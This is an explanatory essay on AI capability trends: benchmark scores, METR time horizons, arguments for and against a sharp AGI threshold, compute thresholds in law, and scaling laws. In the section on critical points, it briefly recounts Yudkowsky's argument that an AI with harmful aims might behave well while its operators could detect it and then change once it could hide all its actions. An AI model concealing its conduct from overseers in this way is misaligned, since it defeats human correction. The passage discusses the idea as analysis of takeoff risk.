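Recent results include both gradual and sudden gains. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, the best score was 142 in December 2024 (OpenAI's o1), 150 in August 2025 (GPT-5) and 167 in September 2026 (GPT-6 Astra). Epoch AI puts the trend since September 2024 at 14 points a year. From GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, the best score rose at a rate of about 16 points a year.

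Meanwhile, scores on the ARC-AGI-3 games rose sharply. When ARC Prize released the games in March 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50 percent. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2 percent in July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent in September. All three used ARC Prize's Standard harness, the software that shows a model the game and passes on its moves. On the same day in September, Astra scored 99.9 percent with a different harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context, so that score is not comparable with the one from March.

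The S-shaped curve that Epoch AI fits to each test can account for much of the contrast. On such a curve, equal gains in capability multiply the odds of success by the same factor. A score of 0.50 percent means odds of 1 to 199, 30.2 percent means about 1 to 2.3, and 62.7 percent means about 1.7 to 1. The odds rose about 86-fold in the four months to late July, or roughly threefold a month, and then at a similar pace in the six weeks to early September, when they rose almost fourfold. The percentages changed so much because the models were passing through the steep middle of the curve. Three results from two developers can't establish a law, but they can be explained without a break in the underlying progress.

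The curve must be unusually steep, though. At 15 points a year, the index rises by about 7.5 points in six months. For that to raise the score from 0.50 to 62.7 percent, the test would need a slope of about 0.8, eight times the slope of 0.1 in the earlier example. This is possible if the games all require much the same mix of abilities, so that a model with the right mix can play most of them. The other explanation is that models improved faster at these games than at most things, which would barely change the index because it averages over many tests. Both are probably true to some extent, and the scores alone aren't enough to separate their effects.

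The index may not rise steadily inside the laboratories either. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, studied internal data at Anthropic and published its findings on November 5, 2026. *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (Infobae, 2026) reports that the company's models have improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, on Anthropic's own index, with a 95 percent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi argues that the unreleased models rule out a steady trend with a single step up at Claude Mythos, though he grants that the public models alone could fit one. METR cautions that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and may overstate the real gain. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most useful.

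### Generality within a time limit

A percentage on a test is a poor measure of how much work an AI system can take over. Richard Ngo's *Clarifying and predicting AGI* (2023) proposes a scale based on time, a more natural unit. It defines a t-AGI as a system that outperforms most human experts at most cognitive tasks when the experts get only time t for each task. The AI system itself has no time limit.

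A one-second AGI has to recognise objects in pictures and answer trivia questions. A one-minute AGI has to answer questions about a short text or look up facts, and a one-hour AGI has to sit exams and do most white-collar tasks, such as diagnosing a patient. A one-month AGI would have to write large pieces of software or found a company. Ngo thinks that a one-year AGI would beat people at basically everything, because almost all longer projects can be split up. An extended scale includes superintelligence by comparing a system with n people working together for time t.

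This makes generality a matter of degree, but it assumes that a task's length reflects how hard it is for a machine. A commenter on Ngo's post objected that two one-month tasks can differ enormously. He thought language models might soon be able to summarise an extremely long book, but would need new algorithms to spend a month working out how a new type of laser sensor behaves. Ngo agreed that machines would not master all one-month tasks at the same time, though he expected them to do so closer together than people would otherwise think.

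He judged the systems of 2023 to be one-second AGIs, close to becoming one-minute AGIs and a couple of years from becoming one-hour AGIs. In the discussion, he made what he called a "very haphazard" guess that t would increase tenfold every year and a half, which means doubling about every five and a half months.

### METR's time horizon

Nobody has measured t-AGI, since it would take a representative sample of all cognitive tasks. The nearest measured counterpart is METR's time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method:

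1. METR hires skilled people, with about five years of relevant experience on average, to do a collection of tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most tasks, the geometric mean of their successful times is the length of the task.
2. An AI system attempts each task six times, with tools and a limit on time and tokens.
3. METR fits a falling S-shaped curve to the results, which gives the probability of success for each task length.
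4. The 50 percent horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50 percent.

The horizon describes how difficult a task is, not how long a system can work by itself. AI systems are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A thousand separate one-hour problems don't make a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could do them in parallel.

| Model | Date | 50% horizon |
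|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | about 4 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | March 2026 | at least 16 hours |

The values up to Claude Opus 4.5 come from the table that METR (2026) published in January, which used a larger set of tasks. They don't include a March correction that lowered recent values by up to 20 percent. The horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, and most estimates of the recent doubling time are close to four months. Models reached Ngo's one-hour mark on software tasks at about the time he expected. But his standard was to beat most experts on most cognitive tasks, which is far stricter than succeeding half the time at programming.

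A 50 percent success rate is also too low for much real work. METR first estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at 14 hours 30 minutes for 50 percent success but only 1 hour 3 minutes for 80 percent, a ratio of about 14. If every task were a chain of equally risky steps, the ratio would be ln(0.5) / ln(0.8), or about 3. The actual ratio is higher because tasks that take people the same time differ greatly in how hard they are for models. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always solved about a third, never solved another third, and sometimes solved the rest. A user who knows which tasks a model can do may therefore get much better results than the average success rate.

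METR does not publish a 99 percent horizon. Extending the curve for Opus 4.6 that far would give about nine seconds, which mostly shows how unreliable such curves are at the extremes. They are also unreliable at the long end, where there are few tasks. The tasks behind the original horizons mostly took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), and the larger set has only 31 tasks of eight hours or more, up from 14. Once a model solves most of the longest tasks, the point where its curve crosses 50 percent depends on a few results or lies beyond the longest task in the set. METR has therefore labelled horizons above 16 hours unreliable since May 2026.

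The trend is more reliable than the individual values. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes on the old set of tasks and 3 hours 34 minutes on the new one. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data with the uncertainty in the human times included, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. But a systematic error as large as the differences between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

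Multiplying a model's time horizon by a given factor is harder at some lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used data from 228 tasks and 26 systems to re-estimate how a task's difficulty for AI varies with the time it takes a human. Difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, so raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 takes much less improvement than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. A steadily improving model could therefore pass through the 2-to-30-minute range very quickly.

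This may help explain one of the sharpest recent leaps, in how well models answer without writing out their reasoning. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* puts GPT-5.5's time horizon for such answers at about three minutes and finds that the frontier horizon has doubled roughly every year since 2019. The same research project forecast a horizon of 30 minutes by the end of the decade. GPT-6 Astra had already reached about that level in September 2026, according to *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*. Fithian's flat stretch covers almost exactly this range, but he found it in METR's software tasks, and there may be no such stretch in the tasks used here. Astra also scored at least 98 percent on 10 of the 37 benchmarks, which leaves fewer benchmarks that can help estimate its horizon precisely.

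On November 20, 2026, METR updated its measurements, adding much longer tasks and more open-ended ones (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). Some abilities are still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), but models remain weaker at tasks that call for judgment. When METR had models design new evaluations, its staff found none of them useful.

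Naam goes further in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, arguing that METR's chart badly overstates what AI can do in real work. He relies on data from OpenAI and Google about their own use of AI. The horizon at 80 percent success on OpenAI's internal tasks grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than METR's trend would predict. Employees presumably give harder work to better models, which would hide some of the improvement. Even so, these are tasks people actually wanted done, whereas METR's older tasks all had clear instructions and results that could be checked automatically.

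## Arguments that there is a real threshold

METR's chart and similar trends describe existing AI systems, so they can't rule out a sharp change in later ones. Some researchers expect such a change because of the evolution of people from apes, the only known case in which human-level intelligence appeared.

### From apes to people

Human brains are about four times as large as chimpanzee brains, but the gap in what the two species have achieved is far greater, since only humans have developed the technology to land on the Moon. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, takes human evolution as evidence that improvements to a mind can bring large returns without ever-larger investments. He argues that size can't be the main difference, because natural selection can enlarge an organ quickly and would have produced humans much sooner if a bigger brain had been enough. He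 concludes that most of the difference lies in how the brain works, which he calls its algorithms.

He also sees no sign that each improvement took evolution ten times as long as the one before. Brains grew as their algorithms improved, even though a human brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy. If extra thinking had been worth little to our ancestors, more efficient brains would have shrunk to save food. That brains grew instead suggests that better algorithms made extra brain tissue more valuable.

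In a written debate with the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky argues that some small changes in design give a mind abilities in many fields at once (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). Natural selection adds only a few genes at a time, and it favoured our ancestors for skills such as chipping hand axes and outwitting one another. The same brains turned out to be capable of metallurgy and nuclear physics. If AI is similar, he thinks, a developer might turn a weak system into a very powerful one with a fairly small change.

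However, language may explain much of the gap. People pass on what they learn, so knowledge builds up over generations, and no single brain could have discovered and harnessed electricity. Language would then be a real threshold, but a species would cross it only once. Yudkowsky accepts that our ancestors may have crossed such thresholds, but he doubts that people are far beyond them. He thinks more may lie ahead, since AI systems could copy themselves and pass on complete skills.

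In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Pope argues that the sharp rise in human ability may be a poor guide to AI. Evolution shaped the brain, but each person had to learn from scratch, and nearly everything they learned was lost when they died. Ability rose sharply once culture let each generation build on the last. Developers don't discard what AI systems learn in this way, so they can't produce a similar jump by fixing the problem. Language models also already learn much of humanity's accumulated knowledge from their training text, and they can't gain it a second time. This seems to greatly weaken the argument from human evolution to a threshold in AI, though other one-time gains remain possible.

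### Whether weaker versions come first

Christiano's own reply, in his essay *Takeoff Speeds* (2018), is that the trait a process selects for tends to change steadily, while other traits can change abruptly. Evolution did not select chimpanzees for engineering, so it is unsurprising that they cannot do it. Developers do select AI systems for usefulness, so Christiano expects people to have built and used systems that are nearly as useful before the most powerful ones arrive.

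Christiano uses this to define a slow takeoff, with takeoff meaning AI's rise from a small influence on the world to an overwhelming one. In a slow takeoff, world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. An economy growing at 3 percent a year doubles in about 23 years. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 percent a year, so even Christiano's slow takeoff would transform the world economy very quickly. AI Impacts, a research group, contrasts his definition with the philosopher Nick Bostrom's, in which a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries and a fast one lasts minutes to days.

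Yudkowsky objects in Yudkowsky and Christiano that a system with 95 percent of the technology may have almost none of the effect. His example is the first nuclear reactor, which was nearly complete an hour before it became self-sustaining but was producing hardly any power. He also expects regulation to keep weaker AI out of much of the economy, so world output will stay close to its trend until a far stronger system appears.

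World output is also an awkward measure because smooth growth can count as a fast takeoff. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* illustrates this by separating the part of the economy driven by AI from the rest. Suppose that AI accounts for 1 percent of output and the rest grows at 3 percent a year. If the AI part doubles every year, total output completes a four-year doubling in the seventh year and never quite doubles within one year. If the AI part grows tenfold every year, total output goes from 100 to 112, then 205, then 1,108. The first one-year doubling now begins before any four-year doubling is complete, so this case counts as a fast takeoff.

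The two sides are also closer than their labels suggest. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano himself gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance. *davidson on takeoff speeds* describes a model by Tom Davidson in which progress is continuous, but AI still goes from being able to do 20 percent of jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them in about three years. People who had planned for a gradual transition would have little time to adjust.

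Christiano's argument is the stronger one for abilities that developers can measure and customers will pay for. It is weaker for jobs that a system either finishes or fails, like the 20-step jobs discussed earlier, and for abilities that nobody is trying to improve.

### A difference in kind

Computer scientist Ben Goertzel, who popularised the term AGI, thinks that creating systems with broad scope and a strong ability to generalise is "at bottom qualitatively different" from creating narrower ones. He calls this the core AGI hypothesis and restates it in *Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023). A narrow system usually needs reprogramming when its task changes even slightly, whereas a person can adapt without such help.

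Goertzel argues that language models are no exception, because the many things they can do are limited to a subset of the tasks that have examples on the internet. Nobody could do many of these tasks a hundred years ago. People went on to invent computer programming, but on this view a language model trained only on text from 1926 would never have done so.

A difference in design need not produce a sharp boundary in ability. Goertzel himself says that all real systems have limited generality, in varying degrees. He compares AGI to life, which biologists study without an exact definition and with viruses as a borderline case. Since 2023 it has also become harder to tell where a system's closed scope ends, partly because developers now train models on the models' own attempts at problems. GPT-6 Astra worked out the rules of unfamiliar games in ARC-AGI-3. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI's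 GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*, OpenAI also reported that Astra found two unknown flaws in a Google browser engine. Neither result refutes Goertzel's hypothesis, because the games are small and have fixed rules, and the flaws may have resembled known ones. But the hypothesis needs a test for whether a system's scope is still closed.

In *What General Intelligence Requires*, Bakshi (2026) makes the stronger claim that general intelligence has requirements that scaling alone can't meet. Bakshi, who works at an Indian law firm, looks for these requirements in AI research, anthropology, law and economics. He keeps one only if it appears necessary for any general intelligence, is independent of the others, and has support from at least two separate traditions. These criteria reduce his 30 candidates to 23. One of the 23 is symbol grounding, the connection between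 a system's symbols and the things they stand for. It comes up in AI research as the question of whether a model's tokens connect to anything except other tokens, and in law, where someone whose words have no such connection can't be a witness.

Bakshi's main premise is that the requirements belong to different levels of description, none of which can be reduced to another. Money, for example, can consist of coins, paper or entries in a computer, so no law of physics describes money as such. Bakshi infers that progress at one level is not by itself progress at another, and that no single advance in design can produce AGI.

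This inference doesn't work. Physics has no concept of money, but a printing press can still produce banknotes. Similarly, a change in computation could give a system an ability that only a psychologist's or lawyer's vocabulary describes well. If an ability can take many physical forms, a larger language model might be one of them. Bakshi also acknowledges that he has only human intelligence to study, which makes it hard to tell what intelligence requires from what merely happens to be true of people.

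The evidence is better for more specific missing requirements, such as long-term memory. A larger model of GPT-5's design would probably still score zero on it. If a developer added a mechanism that worked, many jobs that depend on memory could become possible at about the same time. That would be a real threshold for those jobs, even if the system's other abilities barely changed.

### How often technologies jump

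AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), last substantially updated in 2020, looked for sudden jumps in past technologies. The researchers chose cases that seemed likely to contain them, such as bridges, explosives and chess programs. They measured each jump by how many years ahead of the earlier trend it was. For example, if a trend stood at 600 units and had been rising by two a year, it should reach 610 after five years. Reaching 800 instead would be 100 years of progress in five, a jump of 95 years. They called a jump large if it was at least 100 years and robust if it was clearly outside the earlier trend.

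Of the 38 trends they examined, 12, or 32 percent, had at least one large, robust jump. Ten events caused all of these jumps. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, describes them:

- the Pyramid of Djoser
- the steamship Great Eastern
- the first and second transatlantic telegraph cables
- the first non-stop transatlantic flight
- the George Washington Bridge
- nuclear weapons
- the Paris Gun, a German gun of the First World War
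- the first intercontinental ballistic missile
- a superconductor that worked at much higher temperatures

The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, shows how steady progress can produce a jump. Aeroplanes had been gaining speed and range since 1903, but they couldn't set a record for crossing the Atlantic until they could fly about 1,600 miles. By then they were fast enough to cross at about four times the speed of the best liner. Grace thinks that someone who followed the speed and range of rockets could similarly have predicted the jump caused by the first intercontinental missile.

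A technology may also jump on one measure but not on another. The 1858 transatlantic telegraph cable carried a 98-word message in 16 hours, when the fastest ships took more than a week. But at that rate, a ship would have been faster for messages longer than about 1,400 words. Nuclear weapons were thousands of times as powerful per kilogram as earlier explosives, but AI Impacts found no clear jump in explosive power per dollar.

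AI Impacts treats its results as a loose upper bound on how often similar trends jump, because the researchers chose promising cases. The 32 percent figure also covers each trend's whole history, which in some cases spans centuries. On average, a trend had about one large, robust jump per thousand years, which would imply a chance of about 1 percent in any given decade. Since a decade of AI research contains far more progress than a decade of bridge building, a better guide is probably the share of all progress that came from such jumps, which averaged 14 percent. Jumps this large are therefore uncommon, but not rare enough for forecasters to ignore.

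Large jumps, including less certain ones, appeared in 11 of the 16 trends that measured a single feature of a product, such as the size of a ship, but in none of the six that measured how well a product did its main job. Early records for one of those six, cotton ginning, are poor. The difference fits Christiano's view that progress is smoother in what people are trying to improve, but six trends is a very small sample.

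AI Impacts found no jump equal to ten or more years of progress in chess programs or in image recognition, where it checked AlexNet, the neural network that won a major competition in 2012. But ten years is a very demanding standard for AI. The Epoch Capabilities Index has recently risen by 14 points a year, so a ten-year jump would be 140 points, about eight times the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra. AI Impacts' results would not show a two-year jump, but one could still leave governments and employers badly unprepared.

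### No visible line and no critical point

In *AGI is not a milestone*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of AI Snake Oil contrast AGI with the atomic bomb. Everyone could see that the bomb had worked, and its effects were immediate. They argue that neither will be true of AGI, so businesses and governments would have no reason to act on a company's announcement that it has built AGI. They also reject the idea of a critical point after which people could no longer stay in control.

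There could be a critical point even if no line is visible. The first nuclear reactor, a pile of uranium and graphite bricks in Chicago, is a better comparison here than the bomb. Its behaviour depended on k, the average number of new neutrons each neutron produced. While k was below 1, the neutron count rose and levelled off each time the operators pulled a control rod out a little further. When k reached 1.0006, the count kept doubling every two minutes until they shut the reactor down, though the pile looked the same. Enrico Fermi, who led the experiment, knew what to expect because he had calculated that the pile would become self-sustaining between its 56th and 57th layers.

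Yudkowsky uses Fermi's nuclear reactor to explain how AI research might become self-sustaining, and he stresses that nobody understands intelligence as well as Fermi understood neutrons. AI may have no equivalent of the reactor's neutron multiplication factor, but if it does, people could pass the critical value without noticing.

Narayanan and Kapoor also reject a critical point because they distinguish an AI system's capability from its power, which depends on what people connect it to and allow it to do. This is a good reason not to expect loss of control at a fixed score on any test, but some combination of ability and access could still be dangerous, and a more capable system may need less help to get access. In Yudkowsky and Christiano, Yudkowsky argues that a system able to hide only 95 percent of its actions would have reason to behave well, because its operators would notice the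 rest. If it had harmful aims, its behaviour might change suddenly once it could hide everything, even if its ability to hide had grown gradually.

The essay is right that the word AGI does not mark a known critical point, so its advice about announcements of AGI is sound. But the essay doesn't establish that people will stay in control.

### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

Greg Brockman of OpenAI was vague about when AGI arrived. At the launch of GPT-6 Astra, he said that people might one day date it to "about this time, and I think it might be about this model", according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. He later wrote that the AGI era was beginning, whether with this model, the last one or the next one, according to Business Today's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (2026). Business Standard notes that OpenAI did not formally claim AGI in its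 launch materials.

Greg Kamradt, the president of ARC Prize, called Astra "a meaningful step change" in how well models handle unfamiliar environments and how efficiently they learn to do so. But ARC Prize declined to treat a near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 as proof of AGI, because the real world is much more open-ended than the benchmark's games.

Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, claimed that OpenAI's Astra marked the arrival of AGI, but he did not define AGI. Gary Marcus, an AI researcher and longtime critic of the industry's claims, called this an attempt to take over a scientific question "by corporate fiat". Huang also has a commercial interest in the claim, because OpenAI trained Astra on Nvidia's machines. Marcus judged that Astra might meet one or two of ten criteria that he had drawn up with the policy researcher Miles Brundage. Diario TI's *Jensen Huang afirma que Astra de OpenAI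 marca la llegada* (2026) rightly notes that these criteria are a proposal that researchers have not generally accepted. Still, researchers can check Astra against them, while Huang's claim can't be checked without a definition.

Astra's test results look more like another large but uneven advance than the crossing of a general threshold, which should have made its scores jump on many different tests. On ARC-AGI-3, Astra scored more than twice as high as Claude Opus 5 had in July. But on OSWorld 2.0, which tests how well a model operates a computer, it scored 72.6 percent, compared with 65.7 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It scored 41.4 percent on AutomationBench, a test of automating work that takes several steps. These tests don't compare Astra directly with workers, but such results are hard to reconcile with OpenAI's own definition of AGI, which requires a system to outperform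 people at most economically valuable work.

### Lines in contracts and laws

Institutions still need thresholds because many of their decisions have only two outcomes, such as whether a company owes a payment or whether a law applies to a developer. A voting age of 18 works because age is a rough guide to maturity and officials can easily check it, even though people don't suddenly mature on their 18th birthday.

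AGI was a poor choice of threshold in OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft because the expert panel would have had no agreed definition to apply. The calendar dates that replaced it avoid this problem.

Some laws use training compute instead. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Its developer then has additional duties, such as assessing the risks and reporting serious incidents. California's frontier AI law, passed in 2025, sets its threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP.

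Developers can estimate this number before training begins. The example training run described earlier took 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below the European line. Training on twice as much text would take 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is above it. Nothing special happens to a model at 10²⁵ FLOP, but models above the line are generally more capable than those far below it, and the line lets regulators concentrate on a small number of developers.

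A fixed compute threshold becomes less accurate as algorithms improve. If their efficiency triples every year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, then after three years a developer could match a 10²⁵-FLOP model with about 4 × 10²³ FLOP. The threshold also doesn't account for what a model gains from longer reasoning after training. The European law partly allows for this, since the Commission can change the number and designate a model below it as posing systemic risk.

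## Compute for training: how it limits what a model can learn

A language model's prediction error falls in a regular way as its developer uses more training compute, so lawmakers can use that compute as a rough guide to the model's capability. The same pattern shows how quickly the compute needed for further improvement grows.

### Splitting a budget between parameters and text

The example run described earlier took 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That figure comes from the approximation

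C = 6 × N × D,

where C is training compute, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, derived it by counting the operations in a transformer, the design behind most large language models. N counts only active parameters.

The approximation leaves out the work of comparing each token with the earlier ones in the same passage. In the design that Kaplan and colleagues studied, including this work raises the compute estimate by a fraction of about n / (12d), where n is the passage length in tokens and d is the model's width, the number of values it uses to represent a token. For a width of 10,000, the increase is less than 1 percent with passages of 1,000 tokens but 83 percent with passages of 100,000 tokens, where the simple formula's estimate would be far too low.

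With 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer can train a model of 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens, or a model of a trillion parameters on a trillion tokens. Kaplan and colleagues concluded from models of up to 1.5 billion parameters that developers should use additional compute mostly to enlarge the model. For ten times the compute, they recommended 5.4 times as many parameters but only 1.9 times as much text. OpenAI roughly followed this approach with GPT-3, training it on fewer than two tokens per parameter.

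Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, overturned this advice. They trained over 400 models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, and found that developers should increase parameters and text at the same rate. They tested this by training Chinchilla with the same compute as DeepMind's earlier model Gopher, but with a quarter of the parameters (70 billion instead of 280 billion) and four times as much text. Chinchilla did better on a wide range of tests. It scored 67.5 percent on MMLU, a broad exam of general knowledge, over 7 points more than Gopher.

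Dividing compute poorly between model size and training data wastes some of it, but a larger budget can make up for the waste. Google trained PaLM with about five times Chinchilla's compute, and PaLM outperformed Chinchilla even though it had 540 billion parameters and was trained on only 768 billion tokens. DeepMind's *An empirical analysis of compute-optimal large language model training* (2022) estimated that the best use of PaLM's budget would have been a model with 140 billion parameters trained on 3 trillion tokens.

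### What ten times the compute buys

Hoffmann and colleagues summarised their results in a formula that became the basis for much later work:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

- L is the loss, the model's average error per token. For a single token, it is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the right answer, so a probability of one in seven gives a loss of 1.95.
- E is the irreducible loss. Even a perfect predictor could not always know what a writer would say next.
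- A/N^a is the error that comes from having too few parameters.
- B/D^b is the error that comes from having too little text.
- A, B, a and b are constants, which the researchers chose, along with E, to fit their results.

The published exponents are a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. For a fixed budget, the loss is lowest when a × A/N^a equals b × B/D^b. The two reducible terms therefore stay in the same proportion as the budget grows, and must shrink by the same factor. With ten times the compute, this happens if the developer uses 2.8 times as many parameters and 3.5 times as much text, since

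2.8^0.34 ≈ 3.5^0.28 ≈ 1.42.

Dividing both terms by 1.42 cuts the reducible error by about 30 percent. Another tenfold increase in compute cuts about 30 percent of what remains, so a developer needs about a hundred times the compute to halve the reducible error.

The published constants were somewhat wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the training runs from the positions and colours of dots in a published chart. They noticed that the formula gave an optimum of about 70 tokens per parameter, although Hoffmann and colleagues had trained Chinchilla on 20. The original researchers confirmed that the fitting software had stopped too early, and rounding made the fit worse. The corrected exponents, 0.348 and 0.366, are consistent with Chinchilla's 20 tokens per parameter and imply a larger gain from ten times the compute, about 34 percent.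 *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) shows that the best ratio hardly changes with the compute budget because the two exponents are almost equal.

*Agentic Large Language Models* stresses that twenty tokens per parameter is the best ratio only for minimising loss on a fixed training budget. The example model uses 100 tokens per parameter, and its reducible error by the corrected formula is 0.109. A model with 224 billion parameters and 4.5 trillion tokens would take the same training compute and reach 0.104, but generating each token would take more than twice as much computation. Many developers accept the smaller model's slightly higher loss because they expect to run it a great deal.

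### Why lower error does not translate directly into ability

In the corrected formula, E is 1.82. The total loss of that larger model would be about 1.92, and ten times the compute would lower it to 1.89. This cuts the reducible part by a third but the total by less than 2 percent. The model's average uncertainty falls from that of a choice among about 6.8 equally likely tokens to that of a choice among about 6.6.

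Such a small change can still matter a lot, because the loss is an average over all tokens. Many tokens, such as the end of a common phrase, take little skill to predict, while the result of a long calculation may be one token in thousands. A model that learned to do every calculation correctly might barely lower its average loss. A model could also lower its loss by learning the style of legal notices, without getting better at anything its users care about. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) calls loss an imperfect proxy for performance on language tasks, and this imperfection is why Hoffmann and colleagues also tested Chinchilla on actual tasks.

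*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) relates compute to test results instead. It applies the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index to three families of Meta's Llama models, each trained with one set of methods at several sizes. Capability rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute. At the average slope for the three families, ten times the compute closes a little over a third of the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5. Closing the whole gap with compute alone would take about 500 times as much, though estimates based on a single family range from 190 to 6,300 times. This range is too wide for planning a budget, and the estimates concern average scores, not particular skills.

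### The growth of effective compute

Developers have raised effective compute much faster than they could have by only buying more chips. The estimate by Genewein and colleagues has three parts, and the differences between these parts become very large if the trends continue for five years.

| Source of growth | Factor per year | Factor over five years |
|---|---|---|
| Computation per dollar | 1.5 | 7.6 |
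| Spending on hardware | 2.5 | 98 |
| Efficiency of algorithms | 3 | 243 |
| All three together | 11.25 | about 180,000 |

The first two multiply to 3.75, close to the fourfold yearly growth in the compute of the largest training runs over the past decade. Hardware has improved the most steadily, for about six decades. Growth in spending is less secure. If spending stayed level while the other two trends continued, effective compute would grow 4.5-fold a year, or about 1,800-fold over five years.

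Recent figures suggest that total spending is already growing more slowly than 2.5 times a year. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), the capital spending of the largest cloud companies has quadrupled since the release of GPT-4 in March 2023, or grown about 1.6 times a year. It was on course to reach $770 billion in 2026 and over $1 trillion in 2027. These sums include more than AI hardware, so spending on AI alone may have grown faster.

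A single developer's compute can grow faster than the world's total if the developer takes a larger share. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Even if OpenAI could take all the rest, it would have only seven to ten times as much, roughly the increase from two years of growth at 2.5 times a year.

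### How fast algorithms improve

Estimates of algorithmic progress vary far more than those for hardware or spending. Genewein and colleagues' factor of 3 matches the estimate in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Anson Ho and others, which examined pre-training, the initial training on collected text. Ho and colleagues' 2025 work on test results found a factor of 6. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's governance team, got 16 or about 60 from the same data, depending on the averaging method. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* compares most of these estimates and gives a personal best guess of 10.

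| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly gain | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | pre-training, 2012–2023 | 3× | 1.5× to 64× |
| Ho and colleagues | scores on many tests | 6× | 1× to 50× |
| Epoch AI | all training, best guess | 10× | 2× to 50× |
| MIRI | catching up with earlier models, best guess | 20× | 2× to 200× |

Over five years, a factor of 3 gives a 243-fold gain and a factor of 20 gives 3.2 million.

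Part of the disagreement comes from measuring different things. MIRI asks how quickly other developers can reach an existing level of ability with less compute. These developers have an advantage over the first to reach it because they can use distillation, which means training a small model on a large one's answers. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of its teacher's performance with about 3 percent of the training compute. Distillation helps much less when a developer wants to go beyond the best existing model. MIRI's figure is therefore better for judging how fast abilities spread, but a poor guide to how fast the best models improve.

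MIRI's estimate also includes post-training, the further training on good answers and checkable problems, whereas the 2024 study leaves it out. Post-training taught models to write out their reasoning, which greatly improved their scores. But those models use more compute every time they answer, and training compute doesn't include that.

The data are also thin. MIRI drew a line for each level of ability through the models that had reached it with the least compute. The lines gave yearly gains of about 2× to 30,000×, and some were based on only two or three models. A commenter on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* blamed the high result on two inefficient models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3. He withdrew that objection after leaving them out lowered the weighted average only from 57× to 44× and didn't change the median of 16×. He still thought the method overestimated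 progress, partly because newer models are more likely to have been trained with the tests in mind.

Ho and colleagues' 2025 estimate of algorithmic progress depends on how much capability they expect extra compute to add, because they attribute the rest of the gain to algorithms. The estimate is a yearly gain of 4 times if the slope of capability against compute comes from the Llama 2 models, and 20 times if it comes from the Llama 3.1 models.

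A deeper problem is that some improvements save a larger share of compute in larger training runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared a modern transformer with an LSTM, an older design for processing text in sequence. According to Epoch AI's account, the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. The 2024 study found a similar pattern for the Chinchilla split, which cut the compute needed by a factor of 1.75 for models the size of GPT-2 and 4 for those the size of PaLM.

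*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* suggests that these two changes could account for most of the measured progress between 2017 and 2023. If so, developers got much of it by using a few good ideas in ever larger runs. The three factors in the growth of effective compute would then not be independent, since slower spending would also slow the gains from algorithms. The evidence is weak, though, because the experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ FLOP and the conclusion concerns runs 100,000 times as large.

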